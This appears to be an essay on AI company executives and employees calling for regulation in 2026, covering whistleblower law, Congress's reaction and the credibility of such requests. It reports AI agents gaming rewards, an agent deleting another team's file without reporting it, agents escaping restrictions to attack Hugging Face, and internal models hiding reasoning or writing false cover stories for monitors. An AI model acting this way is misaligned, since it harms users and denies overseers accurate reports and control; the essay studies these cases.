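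The signers' concern about gagging agreements came from experience. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused even though he thought it would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms and Altman said he was embarrassed by them. Kokotajlo signed the June letter and later founded the AI Futures Project. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and told former employees they were free to raise safety concerns.

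Retaliation is harder to prove than the existence of a contract. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, said that one reason was a memo he had sent the board about weak security. OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to the dismissal and that he had leaked information. Both accounts may describe the same events, but either way, a colleague who heard only that he had complained and then lost his job would have concluded that complaining was risky.

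| Statement | Who made it | Employer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Haugen's disclosures, 2021 | One former employee, with documents | Facebook disputed her claims and her standing |
| *A Right to Warn*, 2024 | 13 current and former employees, six of them anonymous | OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement terms shortly before |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | More than 1,200 current employees | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

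### What the law protects in 2026

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a crime or a breach of a regulation. An AI employee often wants to report something that is dangerous but legal, because few rules cover AI. *A Right to Warn* gives this as the reason ordinary protections are insufficient. Federal law does forbid companies to stop employees from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. That helps an employee whose company has misled investors about safety, but not one who simply thinks the next model is too dangerous to train.

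California's SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, covers part of the gap. It bars large frontier developers from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from such a risk, either to the authorities or to suitable people within the company. The law defines catastrophic risk by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. The protection does not extend to engineers in other departments or to posts on social media.

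The European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They can protect someone who goes public, but usually only if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a substantial danger from AI even when no law has been broken, and would stop companies from making them sign away that right.

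Signing a letter to the government is safer than leaking a document. California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, which arguably include asking the federal government for a policy, and the July signatories disclosed no secrets. But most of their protection came from their numbers and from the executives who signed with them. These give less protection to an employee who wants to publish an internal safety report, because a chief executive who signs a general statement about pacing has not agreed to the report's publication.

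### One resignation in September

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned because AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity when he left. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he had spent three years in all at OpenAI and Anthropic, and more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight.

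Several Anthropic employees agreed with him under their own names and kept their jobs at the time. Evan Hubinger replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks added that human extinction could happen within a few years. Amodei published his first pacing essay four days after Coxon's post, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him the same day.

Employees signed a cautious letter, one of them resigned with a blunt warning, others repeated it, and then the chief executives joined in. Granovetter would expect roughly this order if each statement made the next one easier. But the same order could have arisen without any cover, because everyone was reacting to the same events. OpenAI's model had broken into Hugging Face days before the letter appeared, and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents about a week after OpenAI did. Hubinger and Marks also knew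 that Amodei had signed the July letter, so they were hardly defying him.

Employees can also give executives cover. According to VandeHei and Allen, Axios reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their strongest internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this in his essay on 30 November. An executive can more easily tell investors that the next model will be late if the public already knows that staff are worried.

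### How a warning helps a lawmaker

Members of Congress who want to regulate a new technology expect opponents to say that they are hostile to innovation, will eliminate jobs and will let China win. Quoting the industry helps them respond. After Coxon's post, Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio called AI regulation "so straightforward" compared with the national debt, because "Everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated". Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who wants to ban superintelligence, said the people building AI admitted that it could threaten humanity's future.

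Haugen gave senators documents in 2021, but the senators could not claim that Facebook agreed with her. By September 2026 lawmakers could cite the chief executive of the company they wanted to regulate. But Landsman and Sanders needed little persuading, and cover is most useful to members who agree with a proposal but fear their own party's reaction.

Experiments suggest that unlikely sources can change voters' minds. For *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), the political scientist Adam Berinsky showed Americans news stories about the false rumour that President Obama's 2010 health law would create "death panels" to decide who received care. He found that a rebuttal by a Republican politician, who had nothing to gain from defending the law, could persuade people of both parties to reject the rumour. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs similarly found in *Correcting misinformation about climate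 change* (2018) that corrections worked best when they came from Republicans.

Those experiments measured what voters believed, not how legislators voted, and both concerned facts on which experts largely agreed. An AI executive is also an unlikely source only to people who think regulation would hurt the company. Someone who already suspects regulatory capture will expect a chief executive to call for regulation. David Sacks and other allies of President Trump had that suspicion, and the same warning that gave Landsman cover confirmed it.

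### The reaction in Washington

Solender reports that dozens of members of Congress called for action in the days after Coxon's post. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan and an ally of Trump, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. Rogers is the clearest example of cover, because he named the statement that had changed his mind and took a position that Trump opposed. But voters in Michigan, a swing state, may also have been worried about AI, which could help explain his position.

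The senior Democrat on a House committee, who asked for anonymity, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. By then, dismissing the danger may have been more awkward within the party than warning of it. Kuran's argument applies here too, since people can exaggerate their alarm in public as easily as they can hide it.

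*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that members of both parties revived or began several efforts on AI in the week after the warnings. Two House members founded a group to work on a federal framework. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, promoted their bill requiring a "kill switch" that would let a person shut down an AI system. Lieu had already linked the bill to the July letter. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill for a federal testing programme.

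Most of these bills predated the warnings, so the insiders drew attention to them rather than prompting them. Hawley and Blumenthal also gave a different reason in their letter to congressional leaders, writing that recent attacks by AI agents on public websites had removed "lingering doubts" and that industry-led evaluations were not enough. Such incidents give lawmakers evidence that, unlike an insider's statement, nobody can dismiss as a bid for publicity. Senator Mark Warner told ABC News that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment" (*Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026).

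The leaders who controlled the agenda were not persuaded. On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The next day House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would lose America its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Vice President JD Vance sounded more cautious than Trump but did not support the companies either. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* quotes him describing them as "begging the government to regulate them". Landsman had used the companies' requests as an argument for a law.

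Industry support protects a Republican from the charge of harming business, but not from Trump. Senator Thom Tillis openly disagreed with the word "hoax", which may have been easier because he was about to retire. Even he wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself first, and Congress to turn some of its rules into law later. Trump's opposition did not silence everyone, since Hawley, who was not retiring, supported compulsory testing before release.

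The warnings quickly lost force in negotiations over the main Senate bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill within a week. By the 15th they were discussing whether to give AI developers a "duty of care" like the one in KOSA and let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were meeting it, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). On the 29th the talks were at a standstill. Ted Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that the two parties did not agree on the bill and that his committee could not take it up before the November election.

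### Cover for doing nothing

Johnson had also used the companies' warnings to excuse inaction. He said that if they wanted to slow down, they should, and that they did not need the government to tell them to. Sacks gave them the same advice. The advice does not account for the competitive pressure that led the July signatories to turn to the government, but it sounds reasonable to a voter who has heard only that AI executives want to go slower. The executives made the advice easier to give, because in September none of them had named a model that would be delayed.

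The White House accord on 29 September gave Johnson something to praise in place of a bill. He told reporters that the companies had produced a statement of principles with "robust internal controls". In the text they signed, Trump and the executives said that it might make sense over time to turn the steps into law. Roll Call reports that Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked on the Senate floor whether anyone trusted companies heading for the largest share sales in history to put safety before the share price. A lawmaker who wanted to avoid the subject could now answer that the companies had already promised to put safety first.

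Companies can use the same statements to protect themselves from blame. After a disaster, an executive who had asked for rules could say that Congress was warned and failed to act. Facebook tried something similar on the day Haugen testified. It disputed most of her testimony but said it agreed with her on one point, that it was time for Congress to write new rules for the internet. That shifted attention from the company's handling of its own research to Congress's inaction.

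The defence works better in politics than in court. Someone who sues a company for negligence usually has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm, and a chief executive's essay predicting that harm is useful evidence. Some lawmakers want to make such lawsuits easier. Hawley said in September that he would introduce a bill to make AI companies liable, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft with the same purpose. Under either bill, a company that had publicly warned about its own product would struggle to claim that nobody foresaw the danger.

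## What is a request for regulation evidence of?

In court, a chief executive's warning can help to prove that a company foresaw some harm. Outside court, people treat the same warning as evidence of a good deal more. When a company asks for rules on its own product, listeners may draw any of five conclusions:

- the speaker believes the technology is dangerous
- the technology is dangerous
- the speaker's own products are safe
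- the speaker will behave responsibly
- the proposed rule would work.

A request for regulation is some evidence of what the speaker believes and much weaker evidence of the other claims on the list. It is possible to accept one of these claims and reject another, though people often conflate them. Karpf (2026) wrote in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that insiders who warn of extinction "do believe what they are saying", though he does not expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. Nate Soares thinks the danger is greater than the July letter admitted and expects ordinary safeguards to fail. Noah wants regulation, but not the kind that AI companies would design.

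### What the speaker believes

Cheap talk is a statement that has no direct consequences for the speaker, whether true or false. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel explained in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) when a listener can still learn from it. In their model, one party knows a fact and sends a message about it to another, who then makes a decision that affects both. If both want the same decision, the informed party can tell the truth. The more their preferences differ, the vaguer a message must be to be believed, until no message is informative.

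Suppose the danger from AI lies somewhere between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and only the company knows the true value. The government wants rules as strict as the danger warrants. The company wants them 0.1 stricter, perhaps because stricter rules would burden its competitors more. It can't credibly report the number, because the government would expect it to exaggerate. It can credibly convey at most whether the danger is "low" or "high", and it starts to call the danger high at 0.3. The government then sets a strictness of 0.15 when it hears "low" and 0.65 when it hears "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. If the danger is 0.3, the company wants a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by changing its message.

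If the company instead wants rules 0.1 looser, it calls the danger high only above 0.7. In general, the boundary is ½ − 2*b* for a company that wants rules stricter by *b*, and ½ + 2*b* for one that wants them looser by *b*. Once *b* reaches ¼, nothing the company says is believable. In this example, a warning from a company that gains from regulation rules out only the lowest 30% of the range, while the same warning from a company that loses by regulation rules out the lowest 70%. The argument over the companies' motives therefore matters even to someone who only wants to know how dangerous AI is.

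The political scientist Randall Calvert reached a related conclusion about how politicians choose advisers in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985). An adviser who leans against a policy and recommends it anyway must have seen strong evidence for it. A politician who also leans against the policy may therefore learn more from this adviser than from a neutral one. A senator who distrusts AI rules would learn more from a change of mind by David Sacks than from another essay by Amodei. The signature of Meta's chief scientist on the July letter is also more informative than most of the signatures from Anthropic, though he may never have shared Mark Zuckerberg's views.

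American courts apply a similar idea. They normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. When the speaker cannot testify, the Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception for a statement so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited the exception to the parts of a confession that hurt the speaker. Police had caught a man with cocaine in his car, and he admitted carrying it but said it belonged to someone else. The admission hurt him, but saying the cocaine was someone else's may have helped him, and liars often mix truth with their lies.

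In his November essay, Amodei asks for a government power to block Anthropic's training. That power would hurt the company, so the request is evidence that he means it. He also claims that careful companies can build powerful AI safely, and that authoritarian states must not get there first. Both claims give Anthropic reasons to keep building it. They may well be true, but his request doesn't make them more credible.

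People also disagree about which requests hurt the company that makes them. One defender of Anthropic's position wrote on X, in a post archived by the newsletter The Code, that pacing "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers". The defender explained that Anthropic wants stricter tests for frontier models than for those behind them, and would slow only the very best. Karpf counters that the regulations Anthropic calls for all "happen to create a comparative advantage for Anthropic". Each is right about a different rule, because Anthropic could bear compulsory testing more easily than its smaller competitors, but a waiting period would hurt it more than them.

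People find a speaker more credible when the speaker seems to argue against their own side. The psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested this in *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978). Students read the same political speech attacking a company for polluting a river. Some learned that the candidate had a business background or was addressing the company's supporters. Others learned that the candidate held environmentalist views or was addressing environmentalists. The first group found the candidate less biased and more persuasive.

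In an earlier experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966), a convicted criminal had little influence when he argued that prosecutors should have less power, but was highly persuasive when he argued that they should have more. Both experiments measured whether speakers were persuasive, not whether they were right. An executive can exploit this effect by appearing to speak against their own interest.

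### How much a request should change the odds

A chief executive's request for regulation proves little about sincerity, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a chief executive is equally likely to be sincere or strategic, and that 80% of sincere executives would publicly ask for regulation, while 50% of strategic ones would, for publicity or to weaken a competitor. Out of 100 executives of each kind, 80 sincere and 50 strategic ones would ask. The probability that an executive who asks is sincere is therefore 80/130, or about 62%, up from 50%.

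A costly signal is an act that is informative because someone who did not mean it would lose too much by doing it. Suppose 40 of 100 sincere executives would take such a step, but only 5 of 100 strategic ones. Then 40 of the 45 who take it, about 89%, are sincere. The table also shows what to infer when an executive does nothing. All the numbers are illustrative.

| What the executive does | Share of sincere executives | Share of strategic executives | Probability of sincerity afterwards |
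|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for regulation | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| Does not ask | 20% | 50% | 29% |
| Takes a costly step | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Takes no costly step | 60% | 95% | 39% |

The probability depends on the ratio between the two shares, not on how eloquent or frequent the request is. The ratio is 1.6 for the request and 8 for the step that requires a sacrifice. A strategic executive who has asked once will readily ask again, so a fifth essay adds almost no evidence to the first unless it asks for something that requires a larger sacrifice. The ratio can also shrink as requests become more common. If 75% of strategic executives made them, a request would raise the probability only from 50% to 52%.

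Most sincere executives in this example make no sacrifice, because a company in a race may want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists a common complaint about the July letter, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could in theory stop themselves. The complaint is a good reason to think the letter involved little sacrifice, but that is rather weak evidence of insincerity.

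Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains why an action is informative when it is harder for some people than for others. Employers in the model cannot see which applicants are able, and studying teaches nothing useful but is easier for able people. Suppose employers pay 2 to people with a degree and 1 to people without. To make the effort of studying worthwhile, able people need a raise of more than 0.75, and less able people need more than 1.5. A degree raises pay by 1, so able people study and the others don't. If everybody needed the same raise, either both groups would study or neither would, and employers would learn nothing from a degree.

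A company's sacrifice is therefore evidence that it cares about safety only if a strategic company would have found the sacrifice harder to make. Anthropic's delay in training its next model partly passes this test. Any company would lose the six weeks, but only one that cared about safety would place much value on the work it did in the meantime. The delay was also publicly known when investors could react to it, since Anthropic had gone public by then (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). A strategic company might still accept a six-week delay if it thought a reputation for caution was worth more.

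The same test applies to people who resign. Karpf points out that Jacob Coxon left a very well-paid job at Anthropic to deliver his warning but would probably have another job in AI safety within a week. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement terms is stronger evidence, because he expected it to cost most of his family's wealth and nobody was offering to replace it.

A company that asks for a law also runs some risk of getting it, and the risk grows when legislators are ready to act. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both the House and the Senate in January 2027, and that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. Amodei's November request was therefore more likely to lead to a law than his September one, which made it riskier. But a company that expects a law anyway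 also has a reason to ask for the version it prefers, as Facebook did with privacy in 2019.

### Whether the technology is dangerous

A sincere warning can be wrong. The biologists who paused their gene-splicing experiments in 1974 were sincere, but the hazard turned out to be minimal. Even if Amodei believes his own warnings, how well he can judge the danger is a separate question.

Karpf doubts this step. He wrote that practically the entire AI safety community belongs to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clear thinking that has worried about AI for many years. He argues that its members have talked one another into extreme conclusions, and he calls them ideologues rather than impartial experts. If they all took their views from the same discussions, a thousand of their signatures are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgements.

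That is a fair point about counting signatures, but it doesn't show that the belief is false, since people can also learn true things from one another. Some of the best-known people who share the worry also came to it from elsewhere, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, academic pioneers of neural networks who signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. And employees of AI companies have used models that nobody outside has seen, so they know something that Karpf doesn't.

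Selection makes insiders' views harder to interpret. People who think AI will never amount to much seldom join a frontier company, and people who think the work is unforgivable stay away or leave. Employees who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to organise a letter, and reporters prefer predictions of extinction to expressions of unconcern. The employees the public hears from may therefore be more alarmed than the average employee, and more convinced that somebody has to build the technology.

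A survey reduces the problem because it includes people who had not chosen to speak. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or permanently and severely disempower people, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more. Most of the people contacted didn't reply, and the survey took place in 2023, before the models that alarmed Amodei existed. Still, the typical respondent took the risk seriously, though they were much less worried than Coxon.

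The incidents of 2026 are better evidence, because they don't depend on anyone's sincerity. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the July attack on Hugging Face involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which should have had no contact with one another but posted over 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. According to VandeHei and Allen, the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. These incidents show that AI agents can escape their restrictions and that models can find weaknesses experts had missed. They don't show how likely a catastrophe is, for which there are still only arguments and estimates.

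### Whether the company's own products are safe

A company that asks for regulation is, if anything, warning that its product could be dangerous. The request can make the company seem careful and its products seem safe, but it isn't evidence of either. Tests of the products are much better evidence of whether they are safe.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on safety tests. It includes a measure of reward hacking, which means cheating to satisfy whatever scores the work instead of doing the work properly. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to free space in file storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another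 team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The leaders of all four companies supported the September call for pacing, but their models' cheating rates differ by a factor of almost 80. Two of Google's models differ by a factor of eight, so customers could not have learned which of them to trust from anything Demis Hassabis said in September. The companies with the strictest requests also don't have the lowest rates. Anthropic has asked for stricter regulation than OpenAI has, but its best model cheated about five times as often as OpenAI's best.

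That last difference may be smaller than it looks, because the margins of error are wide. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. The gap between Google's two models is far larger than these margins could explain.

These figures cannot show that requests and safety are unrelated in general, because that would take a comparison with many companies that had not supported the call. A few results for such companies exist. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, names Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the developers of the open-weight models tested, which anyone can download. According to Faisal, these models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic but less often than Grok 4.7.

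Cheating is also only one part of safety, and a model that rarely cheats can still help a criminal who asks in the right way. The ranking changes on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Google's newest models were among the strongest on that measure. Gray Swan also tested safeguards against misuse and found that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons broke through GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.9% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 6.2% of the time.

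An agent may also behave differently among other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after they saw a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat succeeded, 94% cheated too, and 34% did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Companies increasingly run agents in large groups, so a low cheating rate for an agent tested alone is only modestly reassuring.

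Gray Swan has its own commercial interest, because it sells private evaluations to AI developers. It pays for the public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, and keeps the test items secret so that developers cannot train on them. Most other public data on AI model safety comes from the developers.

The largest gap is that Gray Swan tests released models, while the insiders' worst fears are about unreleased ones. More than two dozen sources told Mills about the internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. The sources said the models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

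The sources describe two technical problems with checking whether a model is safe. First, in reinforcement learning, a more capable model gets better at collecting the reward without doing what the test was for, even if that means evading a safety measure. Second, researchers have relied on reading the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a false "cover story" for whoever is monitoring them. If models can do that, a good score on a safety test may partly measure how well they recognise tests.

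Some employees think researchers can fix the problem, while others want their companies to stop training new models. There is also a debate about keeping future frontier models internal. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports this, because unreleased models carried it out.

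Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show how many employees share these doubts. Worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, and "many" could mean a tenth of the research staff or most of it. But the doubts run against the employees' interests if they own shares, and neither company denied them. They are also compatible with Gray Swan's results, because OpenAI and Anthropic can have the best-behaved models on the market and also have models their own staff are afraid to release.

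### Whether the company will behave responsibly

A company that believes AI is dangerous is more likely to behave responsibly, but it also has other goals. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks those goals will outweigh his concerns. Anthropic has investors, competitors and a chance to win the largest market in history, all of which are reasons to go faster. Karpf concludes that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". He expects AI companies to abandon any promise once it becomes inconvenient.

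His main evidence is that Anthropic did not postpone its share sale. The company's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise about training more powerful models fits his prediction at least as well. Its later delay in training is evidence against his prediction, but weak evidence because the delay was only six weeks. A choice between a long delay and losing its lead would be a harder test.

The best reply to Karpf draws on his own remedy. He would hold AI companies liable when their products hack websites, and enforce the rules so strictly that the companies slowed down to avoid being "fined out of existence". That would work only by changing what is in a company's interest. In the payoff table for two racing companies, a penalty for racing had this effect, making it profitable for both to go slowly. Concern and self-interest can therefore be aligned, provided that someone outside the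 company changes the incentives. An executive who knows that competition will weaken his good intentions has good reason to ask for such a change.

Karpf would answer that companies never ask for penalties harsh enough to do this. He had grounds for this objection in September, because he read Amodei's essay as a plan for the industry to regulate itself. The objection fits the November essay less well. Stanton reports that Amodei warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, and Amodei also asked for a government power to block training and rejected a shield against lawsuits. But leaving existing liability in place is still much weaker than the strict enforcement Karpf wants.

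Karpf wants the government to confront the industry, but admits he does not believe the Trump administration could regulate AI sensibly. In the meantime he puts more hope in local fights against data centres and in a financial crash that would weaken the companies. Neither would change how a company treats a dangerous model it has already built. Until a capable regulator exists, the public depends partly on the restraint of executives, which Karpf tells it not to rely on.

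### Whether the proposed rule would work

Companies know things that legislators don't about the rules they would have to follow. A company seldom asks for a duty it cannot fulfil, so its request is some evidence that compliance is possible. Sam Bankman-Fried was an exception, since he lobbied for a bill that would have exposed his own fraud. Whether compliance would make anyone safer depends on details that a short public request leaves out.

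Karpf asks, for example, who would pay embedded evaluators, and how much. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the employees beside them would eventually apply to join them, but if the industry paid evaluators properly, they would depend on it for their income. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's books until the energy company collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen had earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it.

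He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges on METR, the evaluation group that Amodei names as an example. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". A law could remove the objection about authority by giving evaluators a right of access. The argument about salaries is weaker than it seems, because government bank examiners also earn much less than bankers, and Karpf cites bank supervision as a system that works. American law makes some senior examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have supervised. Legislators could impose a similar wait on AI evaluators and pay them from a levy on the whole industry.

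Sacks argues that testing would make models wait in line for approval while China faced no such delay. In August he said a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices notorious for their queues. Fortune (2026) pointed out that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Whether models had to queue would depend on how many examiners the agency had and how many models the law covered. A rule limited to frontier models might apply to only a handful of releases a month.

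More basically, the tests themselves may not be reliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model can appear to have a skill it lacks by exploiting a flaw in a task, and might conceal a skill it has by hiding its reasoning. A government that used such tests to decide which releases to block would sometimes block the wrong models and allow others it should have blocked. Vaid's results suggest a further problem for any rule that relies on catching misbehaviour, since rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it.

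Testing can still be useful, and most countries would otherwise have no compulsory testing. But the evidence on whether a testing law would work comes from people who run the tests, and an executive's support for the law adds very little to it.

### Whether requests make the public trust the companies

In a 2023 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, only 21% of Americans said they trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly. By 2025 the figure was 31%. AI companies were asking for regulation for most of that time, but the rise is not evidence that the requests had any effect, because millions of people were also using AI for the first time and the question was about businesses in general. To test for an effect, researchers could show some people a chief executive's call for regulation and others an unrelated statement, then ask both groups how safe they think the company's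 products are.

Research on trials comes closest to such an experiment. Lawyers sometimes reveal a damaging fact about their own client before the other side can, a tactic known as stealing thunder. Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested it on mock jurors for *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993). The information did less harm when it came from the side it hurt, apparently because jurors found that side more credible for volunteering it. An executive who says his own product could be dangerous may gain credibility in the same way, and people may then extend that trust to the product.

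The effect seems to depend on the audience not noticing the tactic. In a follow-up, *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (2003), Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Kipling Williams found that the effect disappeared when the opposing lawyer pointed out the tactic to the jurors. Sacks does much the same when he calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture. His accusation could take away Amodei's extra credibility even with people who have no opinion on whether it is true.
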